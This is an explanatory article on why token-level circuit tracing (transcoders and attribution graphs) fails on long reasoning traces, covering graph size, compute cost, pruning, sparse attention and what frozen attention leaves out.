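# Why token-level circuit tracing fails on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long

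## What do circuit tracing and a reasoning trace consist of?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced one particular token, the word or piece of a word that the model emits at each step. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) and applied it to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. The method produces a graph that runs from the words of a prompt, through features inside the model, to the output token.

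Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. This written working is called the reasoning trace, and it is often thousands of tokens long. Anthropic's team developed circuit tracing mostly on prompts no longer than a sentence.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in.

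Each layer has an attention component and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and uses them to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The units in the middle of this operation are the model's neurons. Normalisation between these components divides each vector by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in range.

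After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

### Why features and not neurons

Neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation, even though they are the model's own components, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues give superposition as one suspected cause. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind an open-source version of the method, also notes that neurons often take nonzero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is meaningfully active.

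So researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activity as features, which are directions in the model's activations. Only a few features are active on any given input, and they often match concepts that people can name. Researchers name a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. These names are rough. For example, one feature that Ameisen and colleagues put under the label "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

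The second network is a transcoder. It takes in what an MLP takes in, and learns to predict what the MLP puts out, by way of sparsely active features. Its better-known relative, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the same activations it received and therefore describes a state of the model. A transcoder stands in for a step of computation, and that difference is what makes circuits possible. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations there and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted MLP output:

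$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ computes each feature's preactivation, which measures how strongly the feature's direction is present. JumpReLU sets the preactivation to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ then add each active feature's contribution to the later MLP outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and true outputs, plus a penalty that pushes most features to zero.

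The cross-layer design shortens paths where a model repeats similar features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path in which every step was a Copenhagen feature, while the cross-layer version collapsed that path into features at layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they make the substitute's causal structure different from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their version hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

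Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. On the 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test left out easy tokens by keeping only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

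### From one prompt to one graph

Half is still too low for an explanation of the original model, and errors made in early layers compound in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators, and the gap between each true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Then they hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed and add each gap back as a constant. The local replacement model then matches the original's outputs exactly on that prompt.

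The correction guarantees the exact match, so we can infer little from it. The authors compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They test separately whether the two models reach the same output by the same mechanism.

The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the features (one node for each position where a feature is active), the embeddings of the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there.

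An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two, added up over every direct route from one to the other. The preactivation $h_t$ of a feature is then the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

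To see why, start from the target and work backwards. Its preactivation is its encoder direction multiplied into the residual stream at its layer and position. The stream is itself a sum: the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers added. What the MLPs added is, in the local model, the decoder vectors of the active features scaled by their activations, plus the errors. What attention added is a mixture of vectors from other positions, and once the attention pattern is fixed, that mixture is linear too, with inputs that are sums of the same kind. Normalisation has become division by a fixed number. Unfold all of this to the end and only a list of terms remains, each of them one source's activation times a constant. (Embeddings and errors have no activation to vary, so their edges are just the constant.)

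For example, if three source features have activations of 4, 2 and 5 and weights of 0.5, 0.75 and −0.2, their edges to a target feature are 2, 1.5 and −1. These sum to a preactivation of 2.5, so if the target's threshold is 1, the feature is active at 2.5. The graph shows that the first source contributed the most and the third lowered the total.

If attention were not frozen, the edge weight would not be constant, because strengthening a source feature could change where the model attends and therefore change the weight. Freezing attention makes the edges exact but leaves out why information moved from one position to another. Newer tools, such as Neuronpedia's tracer for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, have begun to fill this gap.

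Software finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the model, then repeats this for the next target. The full graph is far too dense to inspect, so a pruning step scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect, and drops the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. A person then inspects the remaining features, labels them, and groups those that play the same role on this prompt into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed.

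The last step is to test the graph, which is a hypothesis about the original model. The researcher changes the activation of a feature or supernode inside that model and checks whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The experiment's design almost guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, since attention stays frozen here as well. Indirect effects are more informative, such as whether suppressing feature A weakens feature C when A excites B and B excites C. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another according to the graph and the measured effect of switching the first one off.

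### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method by giving the 18-layer model a prompt about an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG", which is one token for this model, so one graph covers the whole completion.

The tokens of the prompt are at the bottom of the graph. The token "Digital" activates three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All that matters here is that the word starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so they form one supernode. "Analytics" and "Group" have their own supernodes.

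Attention then carries information from these three positions to the end of the prompt, where the acronym is partly written. There, a second set of features becomes active, each promoting a letter in a particular place. The features labelled "say D_" promote a D in first place, those labelled "say _A" promote an A in second place, and a corresponding group promotes the G of "Group". Higher in the graph, "say DA_" combines the first two letters. All three paths meet in a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of the token "DAG". Each group also has an edge straight to that logit, which represents the influence that attention carries without passing through another feature.

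Two other groups of features also push towards "DAG". One is active inside acronyms in general, and the other on an N at the start of an acronym. These features seem to be at least part of how the model accounts for the N already in the prompt. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

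The test changed each supernode's features to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the output at this strength, but did change it at five times the strength. That supernode has one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and affects the output largely through "say DA_". The results support the graph, though the researcher has some freedom in choosing the suppression strength.

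An attribution graph explains only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, even when everything works. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces of a program. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but explaining how it adds two numbers in general requires piecing together many graphs.

### How a reasoning trace arises

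A language model doesn't produce a paragraph in one go. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the model emits a token that marks the end. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens written so far, the probability of exactly this text is the product of the single steps:

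$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each drawn token becomes part of the input for all later draws. Suppose that after some line of algebra a model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" a probability of 0.3. After "So", the trace probably carries on to a result. After "Wait", the next tokens are likely to re-check the algebra, and everything after that builds on the check. The same question can therefore lead to many different traces. The corpus of *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) has 100 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

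A reasoning trace reads like someone thinking on paper. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) cut traces from ten reasoning models into chunks and had another model label each chunk as progress or review (checking, restating or backtracking to earlier material). They also turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked the branches that the trace abandoned. When they edited these branches out of traces that had ended in wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. Material from early in a trace continues to affect what comes much later.

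The length of a reasoning trace depends heavily on the question. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Feng and colleagues write that two early families of reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 series and DeepSeek-R1, often produced tens of thousands of tokens before a final answer.

Traces are longer on harder tasks and when the model fails. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which gave models counting tasks beyond their capacity, the median correct trace was about 2,100 reasoning tokens long. The median trace that never reached a number was about 6,400 tokens long, and nearly all of those traces stopped only at the token limit. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two small algorithmic problems with inputs of size 101. Counts are highest for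 research problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models, nearly all at their highest effort setting, on 113 mostly unsolved problems. Average output ranged from 22,200 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. These counts include the answer as well as the reasoning, but the answer is a short piece of code.

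Some reasoning traces are hidden from outside researchers. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from users of its API, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that some providers display only a summarised paraphrase of a hidden trace. Circuit tracing also requires access to the model's internal activations and a transcoder trained for that model, which limits researchers outside the large companies to small open models. The public transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list cover models with up to 14 billion parameters, the largest being in the Qwen-3 family. Feng and colleagues count Qwen-3 8B among their reasoning models, so an outsider can get a reasoning trace and the tools for tracing it on the same machine.

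### One token against thousands

The model runs once for each token it writes in a trace. A researcher can later recover the activations from all those steps much more quickly, in a single forward pass, by giving the model the question and the finished trace as one long input. The recovered activations match the originals up to small rounding differences because attention only reaches backwards. The vectors at position 500 depend only on tokens 1 to 500, so they are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 5,000 tokens. The whole text then serves as the prompt for circuit tracing. The researcher picks a target token in it, and the software works backwards from there as it did for "DAG".

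Replaying the trace in a forward pass reproduces the model's probabilities at each position but does not repeat the sampling. If the model gave "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.3, a graph with that position as its target can explain where those probabilities came from. The analysis of every later position then treats the sampled token as an input, just like the words of the user's question.

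Hanna and colleagues say the method applies to a behaviour that one can express "as a single next-token prediction". The acronym fits this description because the whole behaviour was one token. The median correct trace on the counting tasks beyond the models' capacity contains about 2,100 such predictions, and an average Claude Opus 4.6 output on the mostly unsolved problems contains about 80,000. Each prediction could be the target of its own attribution graph, and only a handful of them make up the final answer. People usually want to know why the model dropped one approach, took up another and ended with the answer it gave, and that did not happen at any single token in the trace.

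## How fast does an attribution graph grow with the length of the trace?

The number of nodes in an attribution graph grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of edges grows with the square of the length. The edges take up about 4 megabytes for a 20-token prompt and about 250 gigabytes for a 5,000-token reasoning trace.

### Counting nodes and edges

Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per token position. Each active feature is a node, so a text of $n$ tokens has about $N = 100n$ feature nodes. (Error nodes and token embeddings add some more. They don't change how the graph grows, so the count here leaves them out.)

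An edge between two features has to meet two conditions. The source must be in an earlier layer than the target, because the model computes its layers in order. It must also be at the same position or an earlier one, because attention only reaches backwards. If we pick a source and a target at random, each condition holds about half the time. So about a quarter of the $N^2$ ordered pairs can have an edge:

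$$E \approx \frac{N^2}{4} = 2{,}500\,n^2$$

If the features are spread evenly over $L$ layers, the exact count is $\frac{N^2}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$. For an 18-layer model and a long text, that is about 6% below the estimate of $N^2/4$.

| Text | Tokens | Feature nodes | Possible edges | Memory at 4 bytes per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20 | 2,000 | 1 million | 4 MB |
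| Median correct trace on the counting tasks | 2,100 | 210,000 | 11 billion | 44 GB |
| Longer trace | 5,000 | 500,000 | 62 billion | 250 GB |
| Average Claude Opus 4.6 output on the mostly unsolved problems | 80,000 | 8 million | 16 trillion | 64 TB |

Ameisen and colleagues write that the number of edges can grow "to the millions even for short prompts". This is consistent with the formula, which gives one million edges at 20 tokens and four million at 40. With the Haiku transcoder's 235 active features per token, the formula gives 5.5 million edges at 20 tokens and about 345 billion at 5,000.

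We can also check the formula against a real graph. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, traced a 14-turn conversation using features from four layers of a small open model. Their features describe whole turns instead of single tokens, but the same two conditions apply to the edges. Their graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. The rough estimate $N^2/4$ gives 13.1 million, and the exact count for four layers and 14 turns gives 10.5 million.

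### Computing edges and influence

At one backward pass per target node, the 5,000-token trace needs about 500,000 passes. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of active features, which is how Ameisen and colleagues describe the computation as a whole, but each pass also has to cover a longer text. Going from 20 tokens to 5,000 means 250 times as many passes over a text 250 times as long, or at least 62,500 times as much work.

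In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. If most of that time went into backward passes, 500,000 nodes would take about 22 hours at the same rate. The actual time would probably be much longer, since each pass would have to cover 5,000 tokens.

To get the influence scores that pruning relies on, the software first turns the edges into shares. It takes their absolute sizes and divides each by the total of all edges into the same target, which gives a matrix $A$ where $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$. The entries of $A^2$ then cover paths of two steps, those of $A^3$ paths of three steps, and so on. The sum over all paths is

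$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published computes this by inverting $I - A$. For a general matrix, that takes on the order of $N^3$ operations: about 8 billion for the 20-token prompt, which is nothing, and about $10^{17}$ for the 5,000-token trace. The result also has an entry for every pair of nodes, when all that pruning needs is each node's influence on the output.

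There is a cheaper way, because the graph has no cycles. Every edge runs to a later layer, so the software can start at the output and work backwards one layer at a time:

$$r_s = p_s + \sum_t r_t A_{ts}$$

Here $r_s$ is the influence of node $s$. If $s$ is an output node, $p_s$ is the model's probability for its token; otherwise $p_s$ is zero. The software computes the influence of every node downstream of $s$ before it reaches $s$. In matrix terms, this is one triangular solve that uses each edge once, so the 5,000-token trace takes about 62 billion multiplications. The same calculation can cover several candidate output tokens, because $p$ already weights them by probability.

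The feature in the earlier example had incoming edges of 2, 1.5 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 4.5, so the first source has a share of 2/4.5, or about 0.44. If the feature's influence on the output is 0.3, the first source gains about 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.13 of influence through it, plus any influence it has by other routes.

### One graph for every token

So far the count covers one output token. To explain how the model wrote a whole trace, a researcher might want a graph for each of its tokens. The graph for the token after position $i$ covers $i$ positions and has about $2{,}500\,i^2$ edges. If the software builds every graph from scratch, the total is

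$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2{,}500\, i^2 \approx \frac{2{,}500\, n^3}{3}$$

For 5,000 tokens that comes to about 104 trillion edges, nearly 1,700 times as many as in the largest single graph.

Almost all of this is repeated work. Later text doesn't change the activations at earlier positions, so the edges into a feature at position 300 are the same whether the output being explained is at position 301 or position 5,000. The software can compute these edges once and reuse them. Each further token adds only the edges into its own hundred or so features and into the candidate output tokens. The new features at position $i$ receive about $5{,}000\,i$ edges, which sum to $2{,}500\,n^2$ again over the whole trace. A shared graph therefore grows quadratically, and growth is cubic only when the graphs are built separately.

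The software has to recalculate influence for each target, because a feature that matters for one output token may not matter for the next. This work grows with the cube of the trace length, reaching about 100 trillion multiplications for 5,000 tokens. But a modern GPU does tens of trillions of operations a second and can handle many targets at once while reading the edges from memory, so this cubic term is much less of a problem than the 500,000 backward passes.

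### How much text researchers have traced

Most published feature graphs cover far shorter texts. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues write in *Stream* (2025) that many recent interpretability studies, including one led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work.

Open-source tools limit the size of the graph by default. The documentation of *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a software package, lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. At a hundred active features per token, that is enough for every active feature in a 75-token text, but only 1.5% of those in a 5,000-token trace. The pipeline in *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, has a limit of 8,192 nodes and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, or around 140 tokens by the common rule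 of thumb of four characters per token.

Researchers who apply circuit tracing to reasoning traces have mostly split the trace into smaller parts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step by following the strongest connections backwards from the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and builds a compact graph for each sentence. Both methods reduce the number of targets, but a target late in the trace still has thousands of tokens before it, and its graph has to either include their features or leave them out.

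Rosser and colleagues have traced much longer texts by analyzing only attention and leaving out features. Their algorithm, also called Stream, divides a text into blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, it narrows down the earlier blocks by repeated halving until it has the $k$ most relevant. It then searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same next two tokens. On reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from a small DeepSeek-R1 model, they could drop 97–99% of the attention links. The running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and the memory use grows in proportion to it.

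Matching the next two tokens is a weak test when thousands are still to come, because the links Stream keeps might be enough to reproduce those two tokens and still leave out what determines the answer. Stream also doesn't cover the MLPs, so it can show that one block attends to another but not which concept moved between them.

### Are most of the edges negligible?

Nearly all of the 62 billion edges are tiny, and pruning removes most of them. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though they note that the exact ratios depend on prompt length. If the same ratios held at 5,000 tokens, the pruned graph would still have 50,000 nodes and 125 million edges.

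Pruning a graph by a fixed ratio makes it smaller but doesn't change how it grows. The size of the influential part depends on how many important inputs a typical feature has, and its growth depends on whether that number rises with the length of the trace. If each feature had 50 important inputs regardless of trace length, the influential part would grow linearly and have 25 million edges at 5,000 tokens. If one input in 500 were important, it would grow quadratically.

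Measurements of attention give some support to the linear case. *Kascade* (2025), a paper on running models faster, reports that the 256 most-attended tokens receive 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads. If 256 were enough at any length, the number of important links would grow linearly. But the paper also reports that Llama 3.1 8B kept its full accuracy on a question-answering task when it attended to only 2.5% of the tokens, and if the model needed that percentage at any length, the number would grow quadratically. For reasoning traces, *Less Is More* (2025) reports that attention is concentrated on recent tokens and that different heads attend to many of the same ones, which would both keep the number of links down.

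Other results suggest faster growth. Standard attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) argue that uninformative tokens together take a growing share of the total weight as the text gets longer. Rosser and colleagues found that with a fixed $k$, Stream's pruning weakened the retrieval of facts placed late in a long text, and retrieval failed above 8,000 tokens. They explain that later positions have more earlier blocks to choose from, so the same $k$ discards a larger share of them, and they suggest letting $k$ vary. If later positions need more links, the total number of links grows faster than linearly with the length of the trace.

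Researchers also can't keep the graph small by dropping everything far from the target. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured where individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B get their input, using 128-token texts. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to an output token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

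Sparse attention doesn't guarantee that a feature has few inputs, because a single edge in an attribution graph sums every route between two features, and a route can pass through attention in several layers. If each position attends to 256 others, two attention steps could reach up to 65,536 positions, more than the whole trace contains. Most of these routes contribute little, however, since each step multiplies in another small weight.

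The graph's growth also depends on the pruning rule. Arora and colleagues keep a neuron only if it contributes more than a set fraction of the output, 0.5% by default. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence. If 10,000 sources each supplied 0.01% of an output, the first rule would drop them all and the second would keep 8,000. So if influence spreads over more sources as traces get longer, the first rule keeps the graph small but accounts for less and less of the output, while the second accounts for a constant share of the influence with a graph that keeps growing.

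None of these studies settles which case holds for reasoning traces. To find out, researchers would have to build feature graphs for traces of several lengths, keep the explained share of influence constant, and count the edges that remain.

### Training the model to attend to less

Researchers can train a model to use fewer attention links instead of searching for the few that matter. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention link in already trained models. Each gate either keeps its link or sets it to exactly zero. They then trained the models to use as few links as possible while keeping prediction error close to its original level. After this training, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, used 0.22% of its links, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

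Sparsity makes tracing easier. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", attention in five heads of the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the output "small". The original model needed more than forty heads for the same share. Identifying the attention components that carry one graph's edges took several hours for the original model and several minutes for the sparse one, because links that are exactly zero need no calculation.

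Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, far shorter than a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens. They built attribution graphs only for GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for the 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute. If OLMo's 0.44% held at 5,000 tokens, each position would attend to about 11 others per head on average, but nobody has shown that it holds at that length. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach. Fine-tuning also limits what the graph can explain, because the graph describes the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same output in another way.

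### Which costs better engineering removes

Memory is the easiest requirement to meet. A quarter of a terabyte is too much for a single GPU but fits on an ordinary disk, and the open-source package can already move data to CPU memory or disk. The frozen attention patterns are also smaller than one might expect. Rosser and colleagues calculate that one pattern for 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB. By the same arithmetic, one for 5,000 tokens takes 50 MB, and the patterns for all 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B, the model in their example, take about 14 GB.

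Software can also avoid most of the 500,000 backward passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive method that starts from the output, finds its incoming edges and estimates which sources have the most influence. It then finds the edges into those sources, updates the estimates and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. With a limit of 7,500 nodes, the 5,000-token trace needs 7,500 passes, and all the edges into the explored nodes take at most 15 GB. With a fixed limit, the number of passes doesn't grow with the trace, though each pass still gets longer.

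Limiting the search to 7,500 nodes works well only if influence is concentrated in relatively few nodes. The method treats unexplored nodes as errors, so every path that reaches one stops there. If influence spreads out over a longer trace, the same 7,500 nodes account for less of the output, and raising the limit adds back the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

Another option is to train a transcoder with fewer active features per token. Halving that number would cut the number of edges to a quarter, but Lindsey and colleagues advise against pushing this too far. In their tests on GPT-2, the best graphs of a given size came from using a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning the excess.

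Der and colleagues reduce the number of positions instead. They average the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and train features on the averages. For a hypothetical conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, this gives about 5,000 nodes across four layers instead of 128,000. The graph then grows with the number of turns, regardless of their length, but averaging removes detail about individual tokens.

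Der and colleagues also tested their edges by changing source features and measuring the effect on the targets, in conversations of two, four and six turns. The edge weights matched the measured effects less well as conversations got longer. They see this as consistent with indirect effects that build up over longer text and that a linear approximation leaves out. Faster passes and more memory would not add those effects to the graph.

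## Why does a graph for the answer not explain the reasoning that led to it?

Even with unlimited computing power, the attribution graph of a reasoning trace would have two gaps. The graph stops at every token the model wrote because it treats those tokens as given, so it doesn't show why the model wrote them. It also treats where the model attended as given, so it doesn't show why a late step drew on one early step and not another.

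### Written tokens become inputs

In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build, no edge leads into a token embedding. That makes sense for a user's question, which the model didn't write. But the model wrote most of the tokens in a reasoning trace, and the graph has no edges into their embeddings either.

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and the model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". If each number is one token, the main paths in a graph for "408" would probably start at "340" and "68" and run through features involved in addition. This graph would explain how the model added the two numbers, but not where 340 came from or why the model split 24 into 20 and 4 instead of writing "17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408", which gives the same answer.

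To find out why the model wrote "340", a researcher needs another graph, with the logit of "340" as its target. That graph ends at an output node for "340", and the graph for "408" begins with an embedding of "340", but joining the two leaves out the sampling step between them. This omission matters little if the model gave "340" a probability of 0.99. It matters more for the choice of method, which is less certain. If the model gave "20" a probability of 0.5 and "25" a probability of 0.3 after "17 ×", a random draw decided which method the trace followed.

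Even if the model always takes the most likely token, which removes the randomness, an edge in the graph can't describe that choice. An edge has a constant weight, so a small change in the source changes the target in proportion, whereas a change in the logits affects the text only if a different token comes out on top. If the logit of "20" is 2 higher than that of "25", lowering it by 1 has no effect on the text, while lowering it by 3 changes the token and possibly everything after it.

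### What the graph keeps

The graph does include influence carried by the internal activations at earlier positions. At the equals sign before "340", the model had to compute the product before the software could sample a token. The features active there are nodes in the graph for "408", and so are their inputs from "17" and "20". If attention carries information directly from that equals sign to the end of the trace, the graph shows the whole path.

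With $h_i$ for all the activations at position $i$, and $y_{i+1}$ for the token the model writes next, there are two routes from an earlier position to later ones:

$$h_i \to h_j \quad (j > i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_i \to p(y_{i+1}) \to y_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}$$

The graph contains the route on the left, but only the last arrow of the route on the right, the one from the written token to the activations at that token's position.

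A researcher could test which route the model uses by changing "340" to "350" in the text and letting the model finish the sum. If the model writes "418", it took the number from the token. If it still writes "408", it used earlier activations or worked out the product again.

Some evidence suggests that activations at earlier positions matter apart from the tokens there. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) gave a model a word problem about crayons, which it answered wrongly with 19. When they set the activations at full stops in layer 25 to zero, the model wrote a different solution and reached the correct answer, 17. A full stop carries very little information as a token, so the activations at its position probably carried something more. Zeroing them is a crude intervention, though, and could have disturbed the model in other ways.

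Most of the influence may still run through the written tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with token attribution, which gives each earlier token a share of the importance for an output. In one test, Qwen-3 8B had to trace variables through a text. As its reasoning got longer, the share of importance assigned to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The method also got worse at finding the relevant parts of the input. The proportion of relevant tokens that it ranked in its top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. The test used a single example, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

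### Which token should the graph explain?

For 17 × 24, the obvious target for a graph is "408". The choice is harder when an argument spans paragraphs. Suppose a model spends two paragraphs trying to factor an equation, reaches a contradiction and switches to substitution. The new paragraph might begin with "Wait", and a graph for that token can explain why the model was likely to start a correction there. But the text may not identify the mistake until fifty tokens later, and by then "Wait" is itself an input. The word "substitution" might be easy to predict from the words just before it, in which case its graph would mostly show their influence. A graph for the final answer may show only that the model copied a number from the line above.

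How a model splits text into tokens adds to the problem. Dai and colleagues traced an answer of 14 from Qwen3-0.6B, which writes the number as two tokens, "1" and "4". The trace for the "1" led to the equals sign in front of it. That trace may be accurate, but it does little to explain why the answer was 14.

Researchers can make the target more specific by explaining the difference between two logits, such as "Wait" minus "So". In the local replacement model, the logits are linear once normalisation is fixed, so each edge into the difference is the edge into the first logit minus the edge into the second. This better explains the choice between the two tokens at one point in the text, but researchers still have to find the right point to examine.

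*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* automates the choice within each sentence. The method starts with the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability across several possible next tokens. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The method drops the tokens with the lowest entropy. Entropy can also be high at an unimportant connecting word, so the method replaces each remaining token with an alternative and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It scores each token by how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It uses the rightmost of the highest-scoring tokens as the target of the graph.

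This is a sensible way to find the important token in a sentence, but it only measures effects within the sentence and just after it. A token can get a low score even if it introduces an assumption that causes problems three paragraphs later.

Another option is to explain a whole step at once. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that divides a trace into units and estimates how the log probability of each unit depends on the units before it. A sentence's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so researchers don't have to choose a single token to explain. But the sum includes every token, and in a twenty-token sentence with one important decision, much of the total may reflect how predictable the grammar was.

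### Why did the model look back?

Even with the right target, the graph leaves out why attention went where it did. Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with this prompt:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features on the earlier "Sally" have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote the word. These edges trace the output to the earlier "Sally", but they don't explain why the model chose it over the other words in the text. Earlier research on small models found attention heads (parallel units in an attention component, each with its own attention pattern) that attend to whatever came after a previous occurrence of the current token and copy it. Here, such a head would attend to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". The graph doesn't show this because it is computed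 with attention frozen.

The gap is more serious in Ameisen and colleagues' multiple-choice example. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers then searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Changing these features affected the model's choice, probably through attention. They write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

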